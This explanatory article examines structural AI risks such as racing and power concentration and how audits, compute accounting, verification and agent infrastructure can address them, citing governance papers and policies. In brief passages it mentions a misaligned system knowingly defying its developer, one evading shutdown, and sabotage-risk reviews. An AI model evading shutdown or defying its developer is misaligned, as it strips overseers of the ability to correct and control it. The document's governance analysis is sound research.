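# Which structural AI risks technical governance tools can reach

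## Structural risk and the four kinds of technical tool

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk of harm that arises from the incentives and relations among many actors, and that changing one person or one system would not prevent. Suppose five companies are building similar AI models, and all five would like three more months of safety testing. None takes the extra time, because the other four would release first. If the products later do damage, an investigator will struggle to identify who is to blame. Replacing the most careless chief executive with a careful one would not solve the problem, because that company would still face pressure from the other four.

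By 2019, analysts usually sorted AI risks into two other categories, misuse and accidents. Misuse covers people who use the technology unethically, such as by faking a video to disrupt an election. Accidents cover systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, pointed out that both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed. Remedies then tend to target that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for the guilty. The chain is often much longer, with earlier points at which to intervene.

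They illustrate this with the European railway system before the First World War. Mobilisation by rail depended on interlocking timetables, so a government had to decide quickly and mobilise fully or not at all. According to one prominent interpretation of the war's origins, this helped turn mostly defensive decisions into a general war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Historians still disagree about how much the railways mattered, so the example better shows what a structural cause could look like than how common such causes are.

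Someone worried about misuse or accidents looks for a single agent, such as a criminal or a hasty engineer, who could have substantially reduced the chance of harm by acting differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations the risk would stay about the same even if any one agent had acted differently. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where asking how the slope got so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

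### Influence in both directions

AI can change the structure in which people make decisions. The example analysts have developed furthest is nuclear deterrence. It depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack, and better data collection and processing might let a rival track the missiles and submarines needed to do so. A state that fears losing them has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its motives are purely defensive and no AI system takes part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that it is unsettled how plausible this scenario is. They also list economic examples, in which markets tip towards monopoly because AI increases the advantages of scale, and employers find it increasingly attractive to replace labour with capital.

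Structures also shape how people build AI. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person, and commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately disabled the brake. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make their car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

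The Uber crash had an individual cause as well as a structural one, since one stubborn engineer who left the brake on would probably have prevented that death. But the pressure to disable it would still have fallen on the next engineer and on the next firm with a nervous board. The structural claim is therefore more about how often such crashes happen across an industry than about any one of them. This difference matters when judging a safety tool. An inspector who checked only this car could have caught the disabled brake without changing the market, whereas one who checked every competitor's brakes, and could take cars off the road, would have removed much of the reason for disabling them.

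Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can do this, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the usual obstacle is that regulators lack money and competence. Between countries, there is no overarching authority to do it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Bob Work, a defence policymaker, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. Shared rules could in principle relieve such pressure, but they need, among other conditions, a technical way to monitor compliance.

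### A developer's definition

Google DeepMind took up the idea in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a long safety plan co-authored by Dafoe and many others. The plan concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it treats as AI that matches highly skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. It distinguishes four areas of risk by what drives the harm. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Mistakes happen when a system causes harm without knowing it, because the world is complicated. Structural risks come from dynamics among several people, organisations or AI systems. The test for them is again counterfactual, in that changing only one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have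 prevented the harm. Many real scenarios mix these areas.

Shah and colleagues define structural risks but leave them out of their plan for two reasons. First, the category is large, and each risk in it often needs its own approach. Second, a developer is badly placed to act, because the remedy often lies in new norms or institutions that can shape powerful dynamics in the world. They also leave out mistakes, because ordinary safety engineering should handle most of them.

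They add that much of their technical work, such as alignment, should still be relevant to structural risks. If engineers can train a model to follow an arbitrary target, a regulator can require models to meet even a fuzzy specification. That helps, but somebody still has to write the specification and impose it on every company that matters.

The plan later adds to its definition that structural harms are ones no human or AI intends, and that their causes stretch over so long a period that, in principle, there is plenty of time to counteract them. This fits one of the plan's examples well, the gradual loss of human control that Kulveit and co-authors describe. It fits racing poorly, because the problem in a race is a shortage of time. The counterfactual is the more useful part of the definition, and it applies to both fast and slow harms.

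Structural risk is also easy to confuse with systemic risk, a legal term in the European Union's AI Act. The term refers to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and the size of their effects on the market, public health, safety or society as a whole. A single model that helped one terrorist start an epidemic could pose a systemic risk without posing a structural one. Still, the two kinds of risk overlap a lot. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 academic papers and found that systemic risks rarely have a single source and tend to accumulate.

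Existing lists of AI risks cover harms of this kind, but they mostly give each risk a single cause. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. Over 75% of the frameworks cover socioeconomic and environmental harms, a category that includes competition between developers and the centralisation of power. The team coded each risk by cause, attributing 42% to AI systems and 38% to human decisions. The rest were ambiguous or arose from interactions between people and AI, which the source frameworks rarely theorised. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their coding scheme simplifies here, so it may account for some of the pattern.

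The many actors can also be AI systems. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests built from simple two-player games, starts from the observation that well-intentioned and competent agents can still produce disastrous results together. Human societies have treaties, contracts and regulators to contain such failures, but AI systems mostly operate without them. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that are each individually aligned. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools available to AI agents, agents that replace human operators tend to act faster and more alike, and they leave people out of the process. However, the study judged the resulting structural risks to be mostly theoretical so far.

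### Four mechanisms

A structural mechanism is a causal process that produces structural risk. Four of them come up again and again.

Racing means that developers or states hurry and cut back on safety work because each fears that another will get ahead. This happens in the example of the five companies, and it can happen even if no one involved is reckless by temperament.

Power concentration means that economic, political or military power passes to a few people through their control of AI. This can happen even when the technology works exactly as its owners wish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not show that a catastrophe will follow, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

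Epistemic erosion is the gradual weakening of a society's ability to form, check and share knowledge. Unlike a propaganda campaign, which is misuse, it can happen without anyone directing it, through millions of people who each make a sensible choice to trust a convenient answer.

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work that made those systems depend on people. It advances through delegation, which means handing a task or decision to an AI system, with or without human review. Any single act of delegation may be harmless or beneficial.

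Expert opinion gives some idea of how seriously to take the first two. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise. The 272 panel members rated only the risks they knew about. They estimated each risk's chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With no additional mitigation, they put competitive dynamics at 16.6% and power centralisation at 18.0%. Assuming pragmatic, cost-effective efforts by governments and companies, they lowered these estimates to 7% and 11%.

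Those numbers are high, and there are reasons to discount them. The panellists were risk specialists without a forecasting record, some had nominated themselves, and such experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. The difference between the two falls is more interesting than the levels. Saeri and colleagues warn that a risk with a higher starting figure has more room to drop. Power centralisation started higher but dropped less, which is weak evidence that the panel thought it harder to reduce, although the uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

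Saeri and colleagues also conclude that safeguards built into models cannot resolve the structural dynamics behind the persistent risks, and they point to competition policy, labour protections and governance arrangements. This is their interpretation, because the survey did not cover which measures would work. Their conclusion also does not rule out technical work with aims other than making the model safer.

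### Four kinds of tool

That work is called technical AI governance, which Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) define in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". They use governance to mean the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. A technical governance tool is therefore a technical method that helps people with such decisions, not one that makes an AI system itself safer.

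Reuel and colleagues see three uses for technical AI governance. It can identify where someone should intervene. For example, researchers who track advances in video generation can warn that convincing fakes are coming. It can also help a regulator choose between policies, such as a duty to register models and a duty to disclose facts about them. Finally, it can improve the policy options themselves. If engineers find reliable ways to test a model without access to its inner workings, outside auditors can examine far more models, and regulators can enforce safety requirements that they couldn't enforce before.

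They warn that a society that relies solely on technical fixes for problems that are partly about values may lose democratic oversight and create new problems. Some of the tools could also be misused. For example, hardware that lets a government monitor the largest training projects could let it spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate purposes. They write that solving every problem in their catalogue would not solve AI governance as a whole.

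Of the tools in or near this field, four kinds bear on the structural mechanisms.

An auditor examines a developer's systems, records and practices against stated criteria, and is independent of the people responsible for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies auditing to safety and security practices at the leading AI companies.

Compute accounting means keeping a checkable record of which AI chips exist, who holds them and what they were used for. "Compute" means computing power.

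Verification lets one party check another's claim about AI development or use without having to take the other's word for it. The claim might be that a chip is in a certain country, or that a data centre ran only the work its owner declared.

Agent infrastructure consists of shared technical systems outside AI agents that identify them, shape how they interact with others, and detect or undo their harmful actions. An agent here is an AI system that can plan and act in open-ended settings, such as by making phone calls or buying goods online. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which proposed the concept, compares it to road safety. Training an agent to behave well is like teaching people to drive, while agent infrastructure is like traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. One component would tie an agent to a legally responsible person, as a number plate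 does for a car, and another would allow someone to reverse what an agent has done.

Each of these tools applies to something specific: a company, a stock of chips, a claim or an agent. The catalogue by Reuel and colleagues is organised in a similar way, with most of its problems grouped under data, compute, models and deployment, though one part, on ecosystem monitoring, covers the wider landscape. Chan and colleagues say that, to keep their scope manageable, they do not discuss how infrastructure could help with diffuse effects such as widespread unemployment. Like Google DeepMind's decision, that is a choice of scope and does not show that the tools would fail. A tool that examines one company at a time may still change what companies expect of each other once it covers all of them. It remains an open question whether tools designed around single developers, models and agents reach harms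 that no single one of them causes.

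## How to test whether a tool reaches a structural mechanism

A monitoring tool can work as intended and still leave a race or a concentration of power unchanged. Monitoring is one of four conditions that Zwetsloot and Dafoe list for creating collective norms, the shared rules that competitors would all have to keep. The parties need a sufficiently common definition of the problem, a consensus on where to draw lines, technical means to monitor those lines, and political means to credibly punish breaches. Even then, they write, success is not guaranteed. States have used agreements such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol to hold off the destabilising effects of a new technology, at least for a while.

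Technical tools mostly supply the monitoring. They can fail at it by measuring the wrong thing or by relying on claims from the company being monitored, and the four conditions don't distinguish these failures. The test below therefore splits the conditions into five questions. The test is this reference's own, not Zwetsloot and Dafoe's.

1. Which quantity drives the harm?
2. Does the tool measure that quantity, or a proxy for it?
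3. Can an outsider trust the measurement?
4. Is there an agreed line?
5. Can someone hold every actor who matters to that line, so that restraint does not cost the restrained their position?

The order of the questions matters because a tool that fails an early one gains little from passing the later ones. For example, harsh penalties achieve little if inspectors are counting the wrong thing.

### Working through the questions

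In the example of the five companies that would all like three more months of safety testing, the harm comes from the speed at which they develop and release more capable models. Nobody can measure that speed directly, so any tool will have to measure a proxy. The computing power that each company uses for research into stronger models is probably a close proxy. The number of safety tests it completes is a poor one, because a company can add testers and speed up at the same time. A proxy is acceptable as long as it keeps tracking the speed after the companies learn what the inspectors are measuring.

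Some tools are not designed to target structural risks. Brundage and colleagues say this of the risk list they propose for auditors, although they don't oppose auditing for such risks. For slow mechanisms such as epistemic erosion, the relevant quantity is hard to name, and a tool cannot get further in the test until someone names it.

A report can be accurate without giving rivals a reason to trust it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes Risk Reports on the overall danger its models pose. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, welcome the reports but object that they still rest largely on self-reporting. Anthropic decides what to redact, and independent review happens only under narrow conditions. The figures may be honest, but a rival deciding whether to slow down has no way to tell.

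A line has to be definite enough for two people to agree on whether someone has crossed it. Anthropic recommends that developers everywhere make a "strong argument" for the safety of their most capable systems. It concedes that actors may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and it would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Until they do, the recommendation is more a general direction than a standard people can agree a developer has failed to meet.

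The last question is whether the tool covers every actor who could gain by moving ahead while the others hold back. A start-up ten years behind the leaders may not be one of them, but a sixth company abroad with equally good models is.

### Three grades of reach

The answers sort tools into three grades, each of which needs everything the grade above it in the table needs.

| Grade of reach | Answers it needs | In the example of the five companies |
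|---|---|---|
| Makes the mechanism visible | The tool measures the driving quantity or a close proxy, and outsiders can trust the result | Everyone can see how fast each company is moving |
| Makes a rule enforceable | There is also an agreed line, and someone can punish at least some of those who cross it | A regulator can fine the two companies in its own country |
| Changes the incentives of all the actors who matter | Someone can also hold everyone who would gain from a breach to the line | No company loses its place by taking the three months |

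A tool that measures the wrong quantity has no reach, even if it is useful for something else. A tool in the middle grade can be hard to sustain. If a regulator can bind only two of five companies, those two bear a restraint that the other three profit from, and the two will press for the rule's repeal. For harms that one actor causes alone, though, the middle grade is often enough.

### Two cases at one developer

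Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, covers both kinds of harm. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to take alone.

Classifiers that block weapons queries are on the unconditional side. These filters screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic commits to keeping them, along with access controls and rewards for people who find ways around them, on models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The relevant measure is how much Anthropic's own models help such a person. Anthropic can test this by attacking its own filter, and it controls how its service handles every query, so it is the only company that has to be held to the commitment. The filters will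 refuse some chemistry questions from honest users, but Anthropic is unlikely to lose its place among the leading developers as a result.

Anthropic does not guarantee that its filter will stop attackers who keep adapting. A person it blocks can also try another developer's model, and if that model is as capable and has no filter, the world may be only slightly safer. The filter still works on Anthropic's own model even if other developers don't install one.

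Now suppose the same company slows its development to ease the race. The relevant quantity is now the speed of all the leading developers, and Anthropic controls only its own. Anthropic does not promise to pause alone because, according to its policy, the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three labs, using assumptions Gan calls illustrative. One lab that slows down alone achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the same limit would bring if it bound all three. But that lab loses ground to its competitors and would gain by speeding up again, so its restraint is unlikely to last.

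A commercial developer has an obvious interest in believing this argument. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, agree that the collective action problem is real, but they think Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation. They also note that Anthropic's earlier promise to pause was weaker than many people believed, because a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026.

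Companies do sometimes stop alone. After the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A pause for repairs is more like the classifier than like slowing the race, because the company is fixing systems it controls and the repair is worth having whether or not anyone else stops.

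### Is structural risk a separate kind of risk?

Some writers would object that the test falsely separates structural risks from accidents and misuse. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay co-written by Jess Whittlestone, treats structure primarily as a perspective on any risk, which involves looking for the incentives that make even competent and well-meaning people more likely to do harm. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. The Uber crash was an accident with a structural cause. Likewise, if researchers release a model to improve their reputations and strangers use it for mass misinformation, the harm is misuse with a structural cause.

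Other classifications allow for the overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, but warns that a risk may fall into several of these categories. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) instead describes each risk along seven dimensions. One dimension is whether the harm follows a linear path from cause to effect or arises from feedback and cascades. Chin notes that people often call the second kind structural.

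Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, considers the large majority of existential risk from AI to be structural, like the risk from climate change. He thinks the word "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain. He thinks most people fit neither description and are just selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. Rohin Shah replied that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas calling a problem structural suggests that nobody in particular was in the wrong. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep a word for outcomes that the designers never wanted, though he agreed that accident and misuse together do not cover every risk.

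In practice, the objection is that if structural causes do harm through accidents, tools that prevent accidents also reduce structural harm. This is often true, and Shah and colleagues expect it of much of their technical work. An emergency brake that never triggered without cause would have removed the engineers' reason for switching it off, without any reform of the market for self-driving cars.

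But this works only where there is a malfunction to prevent. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* also describes scenarios in which competent people without ill intent hand over control to AI systems step by step, because they would otherwise fall behind economically or militarily. This can happen without any malfunction, and more reliable systems might even hasten it, since people delegate more readily to a machine that rarely fails. The test doesn't need to settle whether structural risk is a class or a kind of cause. It starts with the quantity that drives the harm, and a tool against accidents passes if it changes that quantity.

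### Tools that come before the bargain

A second objection is that the test undervalues tools built before there is a limit for them to enforce. States or companies can't agree to a limit that nobody can check, so such a tool may be the reason they later agree on one.

In a post quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, Anthropic wrote that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. It said developers still lack systems to confirm that others have stopped and that nobody is secretly using the slowdown to get ahead. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development if that becomes necessary.

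In theory, visibility can also help sustain restraint without a regulator. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop when a disaster would end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, they race. At intermediate levels, either racing or mutual restraint can be stable, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it alone. If the danger is high enough, racing is no longer stable. Restraint is harder to sustain when each firm can hide its newest capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds. A tool that shortens this delay therefore makes cheating less attractive, with the rival enforcing restraint. The result depends on two firms that both see the danger, and real developers disagree widely about how large it is.

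The objection is therefore partly right, and a fair verdict on a tool includes both its grade today and the grade it would have if the missing agreement came about. A tool that measures a poor proxy, or that only its owner can trust, could not support an agreement even if everyone wanted one. It also helps to ask whether distrust is what keeps the parties apart. Anthropic's statement was an expectation, not a commitment, and the company wrote that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. At about the same time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules, and a measurement tool cannot settle who should set them.

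### Common errors of judgement

A tool can make a risk visible without controlling it, though people who judge tools often confuse the two. Under its current policy, Anthropic could publish a report calling the risk from the industry unacceptably high and still release its next model. Williams and Freund expect such a report to provoke less reaction than a company breaking a promise to pause. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), which draws on three technological disasters, goes further and argues that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, because the drift happens through those processes.

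Another mistake is to treat a proxy as the quantity itself. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. As Gan points out, it does not address the pace of development. The audits may well make individual models safer, but counting them would not show whether the race had slowed.

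The easiest error to miss is assuming that everyone will behave as before once the tool is in use. In Gan's model, labs race faster when safety research becomes more productive. They still end up safer, but the faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain in most of the cases he reports. Incentives can also distort measurement. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, finding that a model had crossed a capability threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund report that this gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one, which was among its reasons for rewriting the policy.

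## What audits examine and which risks they cover

Audits address the third question of the test, whether an outsider can trust the measurement. A developer knows more about its own models than anyone else, but gains the most from a good result. An independent auditor has less reason to favor the company, but the access the company grants limits what the auditor can find.

Most of the procedure below comes from a proposal that Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, when nobody yet practised auditing as they fully define it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits to meet even their lowest standard.

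### How an audit proceeds

An auditor at one of the five companies from the earlier example must first decide what to examine. Besides its best-known product, the company runs research models, versions built for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than anything it sells. A favourable finding about the main product could be accurate and still give a false picture of the company. Even a single product changes when engineers relax a filter or connect the model to a new tool. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making.

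The auditor also needs criteria, which come from the company's own safety policies, regulations and good industry practice. If all three are lax, a company can pass easily. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing achieves little without meaningful standards and strong reasons to comply with them. They also want auditors to choose some of the measurements, because a company that picks its own tests can pick the ones it does well on.

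Access is the hardest part to negotiate. An auditor might need to see a model's internal workings, records of what the company's chips were doing, reports of past incidents, and the minutes of the meeting that approved a release. Much of this is commercially valuable, and some of it would help an attacker. Companies can limit the risk by having auditors work on their premises or on monitored devices. Auditors also need to keep their tests hidden from the company, which could otherwise prepare its next model for them. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, has tried a set-up that protects both sides, working with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

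The auditor then runs private tests for dangerous capabilities, attacks the models' safeguards, and repeats some of the company's own evaluations to see whether it reported them fairly. The auditor can also compare statistical signatures to confirm that the model under examination is the one customers are using. To assess the organisation, the auditor reads release checklists and interviews staff to find out whether people follow the written policy.

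The auditor writes a report that states the audit's scope, its conclusions and how much confidence they deserve. The company's board and executives receive the full report, a regulator may receive it too, and the public usually gets a summary. The company may correct factual errors. If it has withheld evidence without a good reason, the auditor should count that against the company. Companies may also fix problems before publication, which is good for safety but can make the public summary look better than the auditor's first findings.

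Reports also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues propose that each conclusion lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year, and return after a major release or a serious incident. They would leave the fastest changes to automated monitoring.

### Four levels of assurance

How much an audit proves depends on how deeply the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, each adding to the access auditors get at the level below.

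| Level | Access to models | Compute records | Incidents and decisions | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on and off | Mostly the company's word | Some private documents about that system, and interviews with key staff | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | A partial view inside the key systems, with every safeguard removable | Records of how the company allocated its computing power | Past incidents, decision records, escalation logs, and interviews across departments | About $1 million or more |
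| 3, high | Full access to all models | Detailed accounts with cryptographic evidence of their origin | Any decision, with major ones reviewed as they happen, and internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Full access, including weights, training data and live settings | Tamper-evident logs and checks on the chips themselves | Full access for several independent teams, with surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year |

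At the first level, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor would learn little about the company's other systems and would not notice a training run that the company did not disclose. An audit at the second level can expose carelessness and selective reporting, but it depends on the company not actively lying. An auditor at the third level should catch most concealment.

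The fourth level is for a reader who expects the company to cheat. Brundage and colleagues envision it for uses such as checking a US-China agreement on basic safety standards. They say a very sceptical party would not rely on a third-level audit when the stakes are very high.

That is a serious limitation for a tool against racing, because a rival deciding whether to slow down is such a party. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the fourth level infeasible and the third very difficult at best. They thought the fourth might be ready by late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but they were uncertain about that date. For now, they recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Customers and regulators can learn a good deal about a company from audits at those levels, but its competitors get little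 protection against deceit.

The auditor's incentives also matter. Brundage and colleagues warn against auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients, citing Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed amid accounting fraud that their financial auditors failed to stop. An AI auditor could easily become just as dependent on a few clients, because there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. From the third level upwards, they also want someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

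### Auditors inside the company

Internal auditors have fewer problems with access. They assess a company's controls on behalf of its board, so they do not report to the managers whose work they judge. Listed companies, banks and public bodies already have internal audit functions. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, consider how an AI developer might set one up. The company could hire an outside firm for the whole job, and it would still be internal audit because the findings go to the board.

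Gomez and colleagues divide auditing into three layers: how a model behaves, how well the surrounding systems control access and respond to incidents, and how the company authorises and restrains its own activities. Examining the model gives the most direct evidence of dangerous capabilities, but it costs the most, interferes most with releases and goes out of date fastest. Governance reviews cost less and stay valid longer, and an auditor would also use them to find out who can override a safety team.

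Audits are hard to time well for either kind of auditor. According to 2024 figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, major models came out roughly every 110 days, so about three would appear between annual audits. Reviewing every release would keep the findings current but create more work for the development and safety teams.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have signed, gives companies a reason to create such a function. Its eighth commitment requires them to decide who is responsible for assessing whether they manage systemic risk adequately, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The assessor does not have to come from outside the company.

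Internal audit is weak against the structural mechanisms because its findings go to the audited company's own board. Gomez and colleagues recognise that racing makes catastrophic harm more likely, but the auditors they describe examine and report on one company's controls. If the board learns that testing was rushed, it can order more time, but the company's rivals learn nothing that would make it safer for them to slow down.

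Embedded evaluators fall between the two arrangements. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place outside evaluators inside their companies. They could see decisions as they are made, which Brundage and colleagues expect only from the third level upwards, but working inside a company does not guarantee that access. To judge whether either company has kept its promise, an outsider would need to know which records the evaluators can open without asking, who pays them, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. Even if the terms are generous, the promise binds only these two companies.

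### The harms that audit rules name

Critics say governance tools mostly help oversee misuse and accidents. One way to test this is to look at the harms that auditors and regulators say they want to prevent. The table below sorts Brundage and colleagues' four categories by what would have to change to prevent the harm: a malicious person (misuse), a system that fails without knowing it (accident), a system that knowingly defies its developer (misalignment), or more than any one person or system (structural).

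The last two columns show how Brundage and colleagues interpret the scope of existing rules. They rate two state laws on frontier AI together, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| Category and defining words | Class | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse: "The use of frontier AI systems by malicious actors" | Misuse | Partly included | Fully included |
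| Unintended behaviour: "AI systems behaving in ways that developers and users did not intend" | Accident or misalignment | Partly included | Fully included |
| Information security: "Failures of confidentiality or integrity affecting critical AI assets" | Mostly misuse, some accidents | Fully included | Fully included |
| Emergent social phenomena: risks from "interaction between humans and AI systems" | Mostly accident, sometimes structural | Not included | Partly included |

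The ratings are coarse. "Partly" could mean almost anything from a passing mention to near-complete coverage. Still, the pattern supports the critics. Three of the four categories contain no structural harm by this rule, and the rules cover the fourth category least.

Even the fourth is a borderline case. Its examples include addiction to AI systems, emotional dependence on them and encouraging self-harm. If a company's chatbot makes a lonely user dependent on it, the company can usually prevent the harm by redesigning the chatbot. The harm becomes structural when users respond by switching to a competitor's more flattering chatbot, so that every company learns to keep the features that foster dependence. An auditor who examines only the first company would see the redesign but might miss the users who left.

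Brundage and colleagues chose their categories to focus auditors on harms that can be directly linked to what a company did or failed to do. This makes sense for an auditor, who has to tell a particular company what to fix, but it comes close to excluding structural risk by definition. Their design leaves out harms such as the gradual loss of analytical skills as people rely on AI and the general transformation of the economy.

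The list of categories was checked against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. It covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI or did not cause very significant harm. This is reassuring about sudden harms but weaker evidence about slow ones, because if a society gradually forgets how to check a calculation, there is no incident that anyone could report on a particular day.

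The term "loss of control" can refer to two different risks. One is that a misaligned system evades shutdown, a behaviour testers can look for in a laboratory. The other is gradual disempowerment, which can happen even when every system follows its instructions. A rule that mentions loss of control may cover only the first, so readers have to check which one its drafters meant.

The main elements of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence are ways of checking a company, not kinds of harm, so it does not fit into the table. Whether its auditors ever look at a structural cause will depend on the criteria they receive.

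### The objects of technical research

The research agenda offers a second test of the charge. The next table sorts the 38 problem areas in Reuel and colleagues' catalogue by what a solution would observe or act on. It mostly follows the catalogue's headings. The main exception is the evaluation of downstream impacts, which the catalogue places under deployment and the table counts as observing society.

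| Object | Problem areas | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 7 | Finding problematic training data, verifying what a developer trained on |
| Chips | 8 | Verifying where a chip is, classifying what it is being used for |
| Models | 10 | Making evaluations reliable, preventing theft |
| Single deployments | 7 | Detecting attacks, verifying AI-generated content |
| Society | 5 | Predicting future impacts, mapping supply chains |
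| None of these | 1 | Translating policy goals into requirements |

Five of the 38, or 13%, involve observing society. A stricter reading would leave downstream impacts where the catalogue put them, reducing the count to four. A broader reading might add access to records of how people use AI and the verification of AI-generated content, since both could reveal something about shared knowledge, bringing the count to seven, or 18%. Under any of these counts, at least four-fifths of the agenda is about something smaller than society. The count doesn't measure how much money or talent goes into each area, and solving one problem could matter more than solving ten others.

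The figure also doesn't prove that the other 33 areas are irrelevant to structural risk. A tool that observes a small object can still affect a large process if the process depends on that object. Racing depends on computing power, so checking what chips are doing could support a limit on the whole race. The erosion of shared knowledge has no obvious equivalent to chips. Somebody could verify the origin of every AI-generated article and still not know whether readers had become worse at judging arguments.

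Of the five areas that do involve observing society, one concerns AI's environmental effects, which are outside the four mechanisms here. Mapping supply chains could reveal which companies depend on a single supplier, which would be useful evidence about the concentration of power.

### How experts rank the neglected risks

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues suggests that structural risks are not minor, which makes a narrow focus matter more. Experts rated the expected severity of 24 risks over five years on a scale from 1 to 5, assuming that nobody takes additional measures. Competition between developers or states ranked second with 3.49, the same rounded score as dangerous capabilities in first place and weapons and cyberattacks in third. Power centralisation ranked fourth with 3.47.

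Governance failure, meaning rules and oversight that fall behind the technology, was outside the top five, but the panel put its chance of causing a catastrophe at about 14%, not far below the figure for competition. In a separate question, all the experts, whatever their speciality, chose the three risks that concerned them most. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. The loss of a shared sense of reality, which is close to epistemic erosion, was also in the top five, at 21.6%.

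The exact order deserves little weight because only 0.05 points separate first and fifth place on severity, and only about a quarter of the panel said they had the expertise to rate competition.

The severity of the slow mechanisms is harder to judge. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about risks outside their own field, or that the severity scale misses some of what concerns them. They also point out that the scale's thresholds, such as a million deaths, are easier to imagine for an attack than for a gradual social change. Overreliance might therefore rank low in severity as much because of the scale as because of the actual danger.

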